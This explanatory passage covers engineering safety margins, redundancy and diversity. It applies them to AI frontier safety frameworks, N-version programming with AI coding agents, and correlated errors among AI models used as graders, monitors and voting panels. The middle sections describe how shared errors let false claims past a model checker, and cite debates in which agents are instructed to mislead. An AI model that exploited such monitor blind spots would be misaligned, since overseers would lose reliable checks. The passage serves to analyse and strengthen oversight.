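Even for loads and materials, probabilities are hard to calculate at the extremes, where accidents happen. Hansson notes that test data are often not enough to tell whether a material's strength follows a gamma or a lognormal distribution, two standard curves for positive quantities. The curves nearly coincide in the middle but can differ greatly in the tails, which describe the rare extremes.

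Suppose that ropes of one type break at 10 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. Both curves can have exactly that average and standard deviation.

| Chance that a rope breaks below | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| 6 tonnes | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 tonnes, the heaviest expected load | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 335,000 |

An engineer who broke 100 ropes would expect about 15 or 16 to fail below 8 tonnes on either curve, perhaps one below 6, and none below 4. The tests would fit both curves, yet one gives an accident rate 16 times as high as the other. The engineer would have to break tens of thousands of ropes to see the difference at 4 tonnes directly. Neither curve is always the cautious choice, because the gamma gives a higher probability of weak ropes, while the lognormal gives a higher probability of very heavy loads.

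Hansson gives this as a major reason why engineers still rely on safety factors for variations they would in theory prefer to treat as probabilities.

### How optimisation removes margin

Reserves cost money, so a designer who trusts the probabilities has a reason to cut any that seem unlikely to be useful. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied the consequences of designing this way, using a simplified forest on a 32-by-32 grid where each square holds a tree or is empty. When a spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it, stopping at empty squares. The planner knows where sparks usually land and arranges the trees so that as many as possible survive on average.

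The best layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken blocks of trees where they are rare. On average, unburnt trees cover more than 90% of the grid after a fire. But one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks begin to land where they used to be rare, the large blocks burn. A randomly planted forest has bigger fires on average, but it is no worse off when the pattern of sparks changes. Carlson and Doyle describe the optimised state as robust to the uncertainties it was designed for, but with "hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations".

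Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a simpler version, in which a planner divides a limited amount of protection among several kinds of event. The following example uses invented numbers and a slightly simplified formula. A planner has 14 units of protection for three threats. If threat i strikes, the loss is 1/rᵢ, where rᵢ is the protection against it. With pᵢ as the probability of each threat, the planner wants to minimise

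expected loss = p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + p₃/r₃

Adding a little more protection against threat i reduces the expected loss at a rate of pᵢ/rᵢ². If that rate is higher for one threat than for another, the planner gains by moving protection from the threat with the lower rate to the one with the higher rate. The rates are therefore equal at the optimum, so rᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. The square roots here are about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.01.

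| Threat | Believed probability | Optimal protection | Loss if it strikes, optimal plan | Loss if it strikes, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 7.94 | 0.126 | 0.214 |
| B | 0.3599 | 5.96 | 0.168 | 0.214 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 10.07 | 0.214 |
| Expected loss | | | 0.142 | 0.214 |

The optimal plan cuts the expected loss by a third. But if threat C strikes, the loss is about 10, which is 47 times the loss under an even split.

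If the probabilities are right, the optimal plan is still better on average. The even split does better only if the true probability of C exceeds about 0.7%, more than 70 times the estimate. An error that large is quite possible for an event nobody has ever observed. In the rope example, the choice of curve alone changed the answer by a factor of 16.

Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly accept less than peak performance to allow for such errors. In this example, the planner could give C one full unit and divide the other 13 between A and B as before. The expected loss would rise by only 6%, to 0.151, while the loss from C would fall from 10 to 1.

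### Capacity that nobody has assigned

None of these plans, including the equal split, protects against a fourth threat that isn't on the list. Spare capacity can help because nobody has committed it to a particular threat.

Suppose the planner holds back 2 of the 14 units to send to whichever threat strikes, and divides the other 12 by the square-root rule. An unlisted threat now causes a loss of 0.5, and C causes a loss of 0.48. The expected loss from the listed threats also falls, to 0.123, below the supposed optimum of 0.142. This is possible because the 2 reserved units can be used against any threat, whereas the earlier calculation tied each unit to a single one.

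This result generously assumes that the reserve arrives in time and works against any threat. Money and portable pumps come fairly close to that, but a sea wall can't be moved. Two simultaneous threats would also have to share the reserve, and it may already be in use. A system reaches what engineers call saturation when current demands have used up its ability to respond to new ones. A hospital with ten empty beds in July may have none in the influenza season, so an annual average would overstate what it can spare on a bad day.

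### Objections to the theory

Much of the criticism of highly optimized tolerance concerns Carlson and Doyle's further claim that optimisation explains why the sizes of fires, power cuts and other disasters often follow a power law. Under a power law, very large events are far more common than a bell curve would predict. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that their derivation must assume other power laws to produce this one. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, add that on a logarithmic plot of fire sizes the forest model gives a slope of −3/2, whereas real forest fires give −1/2. Manning and colleagues answer that the slope depends on how plentiful the protection is, and that a version of the model with scarce protection matches the wildfire data.

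This dispute matters little for safety margins. Carlson and Doyle themselves call power laws the least consequential feature of their optimised systems.

Newman and colleagues also raise a more important objection, that the problem lies in the planner's goal rather than in optimisation itself. The planner in the forest model maximises only the average harvest, so losing the whole forest once counts the same as losing a tenth of it ten times. When they changed the goal to penalise large losses, very large fires became much rarer, and the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger penalty. On this account, designers can keep a margin by including disasters properly in the goal. Newman and colleagues warn that yield could fall further in other models. They also only conjecture that the cautious layout would cope better with faulty firebreaks or a new pattern of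 sparks, the case most relevant to unforeseen disruptions.

Another objection is that real systems rarely have a single planner. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) models them as the joint result of many self-interested players. Shared reserves are probably harder to maintain with many players, because an owner who pays for a firebreak also protects neighbours who paid nothing.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest is only a toy model, but the trade-off between performance and robustness also appears elsewhere. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found mathematical and numerical evidence of it in networks with linear dynamics, where effects are proportional to their causes. Such a network can respond efficiently to signals or tolerate changes in its connections, but it can't maximize both.

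### What a margin could mean for AI

It is hard to give an AI model a safety margin because its load can't be measured the way a rope's can be measured in tonnes. Doubling the length of a question doesn't double the load, and a model may answer a hard question correctly and then fail on an easy one with unusual wording. Engineers can more easily add the margin to the system around the model. For example, a hospital that uses AI to forecast its electricity demand could run enough generators to supply 30% more than the forecast. This would cover moderate underestimates whatever their cause, but not a forecast of a tenth of the true demand.

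Frontier AI developers have tried to build margins into their safety frameworks, the published policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. Other industries state their limits as probabilities of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards. They are using ability as a proxy for risk, although risk also depends on outside conditions, such as who wants to misuse the model.

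Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route, such as a cyberattack. The alert thresholds are designed to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so the buffer between the two must be at least as large as the progress expected between assessments.

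Suppose, for example, that danger begins at 80 points on some test, models improve by 4 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and the tests may understate a model's ability by 5 points. The developer then needs a buffer of 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 points, so the alert should be set at 63. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the developer can either lower the alert to 51 or keep it at 63 and test every six weeks. Google's framework allows either kind of response.

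The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) explicitly commits signatories to applying a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. This commitment is in the safety chapter, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The margin must account for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that people get round. Companies must also describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office.

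These allowances resemble those a rope designer makes for heavier loads, faulty theory and weak material. The Code's examples don't include an unknown failure mechanism, and a margin on cyber capability can't protect against a danger for which nobody has defined a tier. The Code deals with this separately by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It sets no minimum size for the margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose how much risk they find acceptable but must set the tiers in advance so that they can't adjust them just before a release.

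### What undermines these buffers

A buffer is useful only if the safeguards can be ready before the model crosses it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, two weeks later, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting its framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A developer with no spare computing power would have to slow its other work to run such monitoring.

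A company that benefits from releasing a model may also be able to change the thresholds used to judge its safety. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, Google may update the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the original alert was too cautious, but it also gives a company a way to use up its safety margin under commercial pressure. Companies can also revise the frameworks themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic had put off defining a cyber threshold in one version of its policy, then dropped the category in version 3.0, published in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends that revision on balance, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a fair point,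 but a safety margin has to be measured from a fixed threshold.

It is also unclear how much harm a given threshold represents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. Without that link, nobody can tell whether a model just below a threshold is already too dangerous.

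Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm per year as a common unit for the misuse of AI. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the figure for a world without AI. For example, suppose AI raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 and the success rate from 2% to 3%, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm rises from $20 million to $45 million, so AI adds $25 million.

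This would give AI something like a load in known units, and regulators could then require a safety factor on it. But the inputs are still too rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of their other values are illustrative guesses. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure.

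Many developers avoid absolute figures by judging marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline that may be a competitor's latest model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anybody noticing. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. A fixed limit like the one in aviation would reveal the increase, but setting it would require estimates of harm researchers do not yet have.

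## Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means adding parts that can do the job when another part fails. It lets a system survive some failures that no safety margin would have prevented. For example, making a rope thicker doesn't help if its hook opens, but a second rope on its own hook can still hold the load.

The backup could be a second rope identical to the first, or something different, such as a steel chain. An identical rope is enough if the first fails because of a flaw in that particular rope. But suppose fumes from a nearby workshop are slowly weakening this type of fibre without anyone knowing. Both ropes will weaken, but the chain will probably hold, because something that damages fibre is unlikely to damage steel in the same way. An identical backup helps against an unforeseen cause only if that cause leaves one of the copies unaffected. If it affects every copy, only a backup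 that works differently can help.

Engineers call this second approach diversity. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes it as "a protection against uncertainty" and observes that engineers use more of it when the uncertainty or the stakes are greater. A nuclear plant, for example, may have shutdown rods, boron-treated water and a concrete containment building, which protect the public by different physical means.

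### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

If n parts fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is pⁿ. Suppose a hospital's generator fails to start one time in 100. Two independent generators would both fail one time in 10,000, and three would all fail one time in a million.

These figures are far too low if one cause, such as a delivery of bad fuel or a mistake a mechanic repeats on each machine, can disable several generators at once. This is called a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on these failures since the 1970s. When the NRC models a plant, it groups parts that share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment, because one cause is more likely to disable them together.

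The simplest model uses a number called the beta factor, β, which is the share of each part's failures that come from a cause affecting all the parts. Then

chance that all n parts fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The table uses invented figures, with p = 1% and β = 5%.

| Identical generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
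| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The fourth generator adds almost nothing, because with three the common cause already accounts for more than 99% of the risk. The hospital would do better to buy two generators of different makes and have different firms fuel and service them. If that cut β to 0.5%, both generators would fail together about one time in 6,700, less than a third as often as four identical ones.

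ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* works through a similar case for two computer disks that back each other up. The calculated chance of losing both within a year is 0.0003 if common causes of failure are ignored and 0.0016 if they are included.

The model is less reliable for unforeseen disruptions because engineers usually estimate β from records of past failures, which can't include a cause that has never occurred. The backups also have to differ along the whole path to the patient, including circuits like the ones in NYU Langone's basement.

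### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Identical copies of a program offer no protection against a mistake in its code, because every copy fails in the same way on the same input. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. Its main advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, conjectured that teams working separately would rarely make errors that coincide. Some engineers went further and assumed that the failures would be statistically independent, which would let them multiply failure rates as in the first column of the generator table.

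Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describe how they tested that assumption. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, using 15 mostly geometric conditions. The programs that passed 200 screening tests then ran on a million inputs that imitated real use.

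Six programs in the experiment never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. But according to the 1986 paper on the experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates could not explain them.

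Majority voting still helped. The average group of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015%, nearly 500 times lower than a single program's. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than 25.

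Avizienis and three of his former students attacked the experiment for several years.

| Criticism | Knight and Leveson's reply |
|---|---|
| Students wrote poor programs by casual methods | The programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates |
| 200 acceptance tests were too few | The students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests only screened entries to the experiment |
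| A six-page specification left little room for variety | It was short because it left the method open, whereas a 64-page UCLA specification dictated the algorithms |
| Programs that give different wrong answers should not count as failing together | A system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed |
| Better-run experiments at UCLA found few shared faults | Those experiments counted similar faults but did not test whether failures coincided, and quite different faults can cause failures on the same input |

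The reply's most convincing point is that other researchers confirmed the result. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did the same analysis on 20 programs written for another task and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Bishop reports that in that experiment, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate by a factor of only about four on average, compared with a single program.

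The critics' objections to the method had some merit, though. In a later experiment with a stricter development process, programmers made fewer shared mistakes and voting cut failures about 13-fold. The interceptor task may also have been an unusually unfavourable test. It combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition has no effect when another condition is true. Unrelated faults therefore tend to cause failures on the same inputs, those where no other condition is true.

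Knight and Leveson told engineers not to rely on N-version programming for reliability as extreme as aviation's one-in-a-billion failure limit, but they did not tell them to give it up.

### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Programmers who work separately and don't influence each other can still find the same inputs difficult, which makes their programs more likely to fail together. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

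Eckhardt and Lee published this argument in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later showed that the opposite can also happen. If two teams use different enough methods, they may find different inputs hard, and their programs may fail together less often than independence predicts. Bishop describes two programs with faults in similar functions, where one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0. Only one of those answers could be wrong at any time, so the two faults never caused a joint failure.

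Teams also share the specification, so an error in it may appear in every team's version. In a German experiment on reactor software, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Bishop therefore suggests diversity at a higher level where possible, with separate systems that protect against the same danger in different ways. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms.

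Diversity can also create problems that identical copies don't have. When two trains approach a junction, a signalling program may correctly stop either one. If two programs choose different trains and the system votes on each signal separately, the result may be a plan that neither program proposed. Designers can require the programs to agree at set points, but every such requirement makes the programs more alike.

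### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers to write one program is expensive, but AI coding agents can produce dozens of versions cheaply. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original interceptor specification to 23 models running in five agent tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-test screening and were then run on a million random inputs.

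This time 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

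Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that voted, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

Those results are good, but a few programs account for much of them. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and the other two members of a group could outvote it whenever it was wrong alone. In 10,296 of the groups of three, at least two programs never failed, so the majority was always correct. In the remaining 7,000 groups, at least two members had faults, but 1,548 of these groups never failed because their members' faults appeared on different inputs. The other 5,452 failed an average of about 416 times, close to the maximum of 419 for any group of three. Voting therefore removed nearly all the faults unique to one program but not the widely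 shared ones.

Redundancy can still be useful when programs don't fail independently. Independence would determine exactly how often they fail together, but voting reduces failures as long as the majority is right on enough of the inputs where a single program would have been wrong. The number of failures that remain depends on the faults the programs share, so nobody can calculate it from their separate failure rates.

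A developer who chose Codex could have done equally well without voting, since all 11 Codex programs that passed the screening were free of failures. But every program in the trial had passed the same 200 tests, so the screening gave no reason to prefer Codex. The trial also used only one task, and its specification has been public for decades, so the models' training data may have included discussions of it.

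### Two AI models checking the same claim

Many companies use one AI model to grade or monitor another's work. If both models make the same mistakes, the checker misses the errors it is supposed to catch.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims. Suppose the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and, for equally accurate models, 1 if they always err together. The chance that both accept a false claim is

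p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.36, 9.8% do. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers that only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates with r still at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

The measured effect of mixing models was similarly small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. In their main comparison, they read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. For a company choosing a checker, accuracy therefore probably matters more than which developer made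 it.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them. This method misses a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

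The usual defence against one model's mistakes is to ask several and take a vote. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, if N equally accurate voters have errors with an average correlation of r, the variance of their average vote is 1 + (N − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing N by this factor gives the number of independent voters who would be equally informative:

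effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten voters with r = 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent voters. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a million such voters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

Several researchers have measured r. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents running on small models answered two-option questions about common misconceptions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasts of 568 real events.

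| Panel | Correlation r | Effective number | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents on the same model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ten agents on different models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three forecasters from three companies (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because Spiro measures error as the gap between a forecast and what happened, which itself creates some of the correlation. For example, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any special bias. Kohli's comparison is better because it uses the same questions for people and models. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, and the models between 2.2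 and 2.5.

Better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of small models, it raised the correlation (r) from 0.56 to 0.80.

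An average correlation can also hide the worst case, in which every member is wrong at once, just as bad fuel stops every generator. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that for 67 models answering open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, calculations from pairwise correlation understate how often every member is wrong by a factor of between 2.5 and 8.3. No method of picking the best answer can help on the questions that every member gets wrong.

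When a user asks a single model the same question many times, its answers can look like agreement among a panel. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. In one set of results, a model's answers were highly consistent on 77% of the science entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

### When a vote beats the best member

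In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The table compares the vote's result with those of Kohli and of Begin and colleagues.

| Test | Group | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, vote of 15 (Manrique and colleagues) | 84.3% | 90.5% (best) |
| Sentence comparison, vote of nine (Kohli) | 72.0% | 71.8% (best) |
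| Sentence comparison, second set (Kohli) | 77.7% | 84.2% (best) |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, vote of nine (Kohli) | 88.7% | 91.2% (best) |
| Common misconceptions, ten agents betting in a market (Begin and colleagues) | 67.6% | 70.2% (same model alone) |
| Common misconceptions, ten agents debating (Begin and colleagues) | 74.0% | 70.2% (same model alone) |

The market's shortfall is within the margin of error, so the safer reading is that the extra agents added nothing. Increasing their number from five to 40 made no difference either. The debate did better, even with one agent instructed to mislead the others. The debate's accuracy fell to 44% when nine of the ten agents were misleading.

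On the legal questions, Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, and the figures support this explanation. The models averaged about 75%, and a majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would have been correct about 98% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this does not support the researchers' conclusion that the group "knows" the answers, because with four options per question, 15 people guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

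A majority vote among models can be less accurate than its best member even when their errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two others 75%. The majority is right only 92% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best one. If all three were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which draws on more than 767,000 model answers, supports this. Pooling models with equal weights worked best when they were similar in strength and made different mistakes. When one model was much stronger, pooling helped only if the weaker one had a small weight.

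Groups of different models have done well in some tests. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), one such group scored 82.5% on a mathematics competition, and a comparison with copies of its best member indicated that the gain came from the mixture. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in mixed committees differed enough for voting to work in practice. Giving copies of one model different instructions is less reliable. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning different strategies to copies of a model did not produce the expected gain in competition mathematics, while Begin and colleagues found that assigning roles such as sceptic and domain expert lowered r from 0.60 to 0.44.

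Comparing a panel with the best single model also sets a high bar, because identifying that model requires an answer key. Kohli's nine judges averaged about 68% on the first set of sentences, so the panel's 72% was better than choosing a judge at random. The coding agents showed the same pattern. Voting protects buyers who can't tell which model is best, as is usually the case when a new kind of problem appears, but it protects them little if the problem misleads all the models in the same way.

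### Using checks that fail differently

A check that doesn't use a language model is often a better backup against unforeseen errors than a second model. The online shop that lets an agent change its software could have a second model review each change. It could also run the change on a copy of the database and count the orders before and after. The count would reveal missing orders even if both models had made the same mistake about the change, but it would not reveal a leak of customers' data.

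Designers can also treat disagreement between programs as an alarm instead of following the majority. Bishop compares three programs that vote with a pair that shuts the system down whenever they differ. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, at least two of the three will be faultless 97% of the time, while at least one of the pair will be faultless 99% of the time. The pair is safer because one faultless program is enough to trigger a shutdown if the other fails. But it stops the system more often, so it suits a reactor better than an aircraft in flight. In Airbus flight controls, when a pair of computers disagrees, another pair with a different mix of software functions takes over instead.

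## Limiting how far a failure spreads

A backup keeps a job going when the main part fails, but it can't stop damage from spreading. If a hospital's generator catches fire and the backup is in the same room, the hospital may lose both. Designers therefore also try to limit how much else a single failure can damage. These limits can work even when nobody foresaw the cause. A fire door, for example, holds back smoke whatever started the fire.

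### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they depend on one another. Interactions are linear when they follow a sequence that operators expect and can see, as on an assembly line. They are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. Coupling is tight when one step quickly leads to the next and nobody can pause the process, change the order or substitute something else. It is loose when people have the time and flexibility to do those things.

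| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It began when the pumps supplying water to carry away the reactor's heat stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left their valves closed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had shut, because the light responded to the command to close rather than to the valve's position. The light and a gauge misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

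Perrow argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have what he called normal accidents, however much care people take. He meant that the accidents are built into the system, and he accepted that they would be rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also thought no organisation could manage such a system well, because complexity requires people on the spot to have the freedom to investigate, while tight coupling requires immediate, drilled responses set from above.

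Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and called the successful cases high-reliability organisations. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees danger can halt flight operations. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubted that Three Mile Island fitted Perrow's theory. A relief valve had stuck open in the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water, but the crew in Pennsylvania never received the warning. But the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of US nuclear weapons, found a long series of near misses, and concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide.

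The claim is hard to test, partly because Perrow gave no scale for measuring complexity or coupling. A clean record at one plant is also weak evidence that its methods have reduced the risk. If every plant had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, about 96% of plants would run for 40 years without one. Yet 400 such plants would together have an accident every two and a half years on average.

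Designers don't have to settle this dispute to act on half of Perrow's theory, because loosening the coupling reduces the harm from a failure whether or not somebody could have prevented it. The effect can also be surprisingly large. If each failed part brings down R others on average, one initial failure in a large system leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

failures, as long as R is below 1. Suppose a failed computer can pass its fault to 10 others, with a 9% chance for each. R is then 0.9, and the average total is 10 computers. With an eleventh connection, R is 0.99 and the average is 100. Once R reaches 1, nothing but the size of the system limits the spread. Nobody knows R for a disruption that nobody has imagined, but fewer or slower connections lower it for many causes at once.

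### Modules, delays and compartments

Modularity means building a system from separate elements so that, as Brtis and colleagues put it, changing one has little effect on the others. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated the benefit with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished work falls apart. If there is a 1% chance of a call while each part is being added, a watchmaker who assembles the whole watch in one go finishes about one attempt in 23,000. A watchmaker who first builds stable modules of ten parts finishes a module nine times out of ten, and a call destroys only the module being assembled.

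Delays give people or machines time to react before a failure reaches the next part of a system. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading, paused the main stock-index futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. But a badly set circuit breaker can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, apparently because traders rushed to sell while they still could, and regulators suspended the rule.

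Segmentation puts physical or logical walls between parts. The *Titanic*'s hull had 16 watertight compartments, and Hansson notes that the ship could float safely with four of them flooded. The iceberg opened more than four. The walls didn't reach high enough, so as the bow sank, water spilled over each wall into the next compartment.

### Lifeboats on an unsinkable ship

The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people believed it was unsinkable, and about 1,500 people died. Hansson argues that a better early barrier, such as the hull, does not justify weakening a later one, such as the lifeboats. He imagines a shipbuilder about to repeat the mistake because his calculations make lifeboats look absurdly expensive.

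Arithmetic shows why the mistake is tempting. Suppose lifeboats cost $1 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank. If the ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking during its life, the boats save one life on average, at a cost of $1 million. If a better hull cuts the calculated chance to 1 in a million, the same boats cost $1 billion per life saved. They would still save 1,000 people in a sinking, but their apparent value has fallen a thousandfold because of one calculated probability, which may be wrong.

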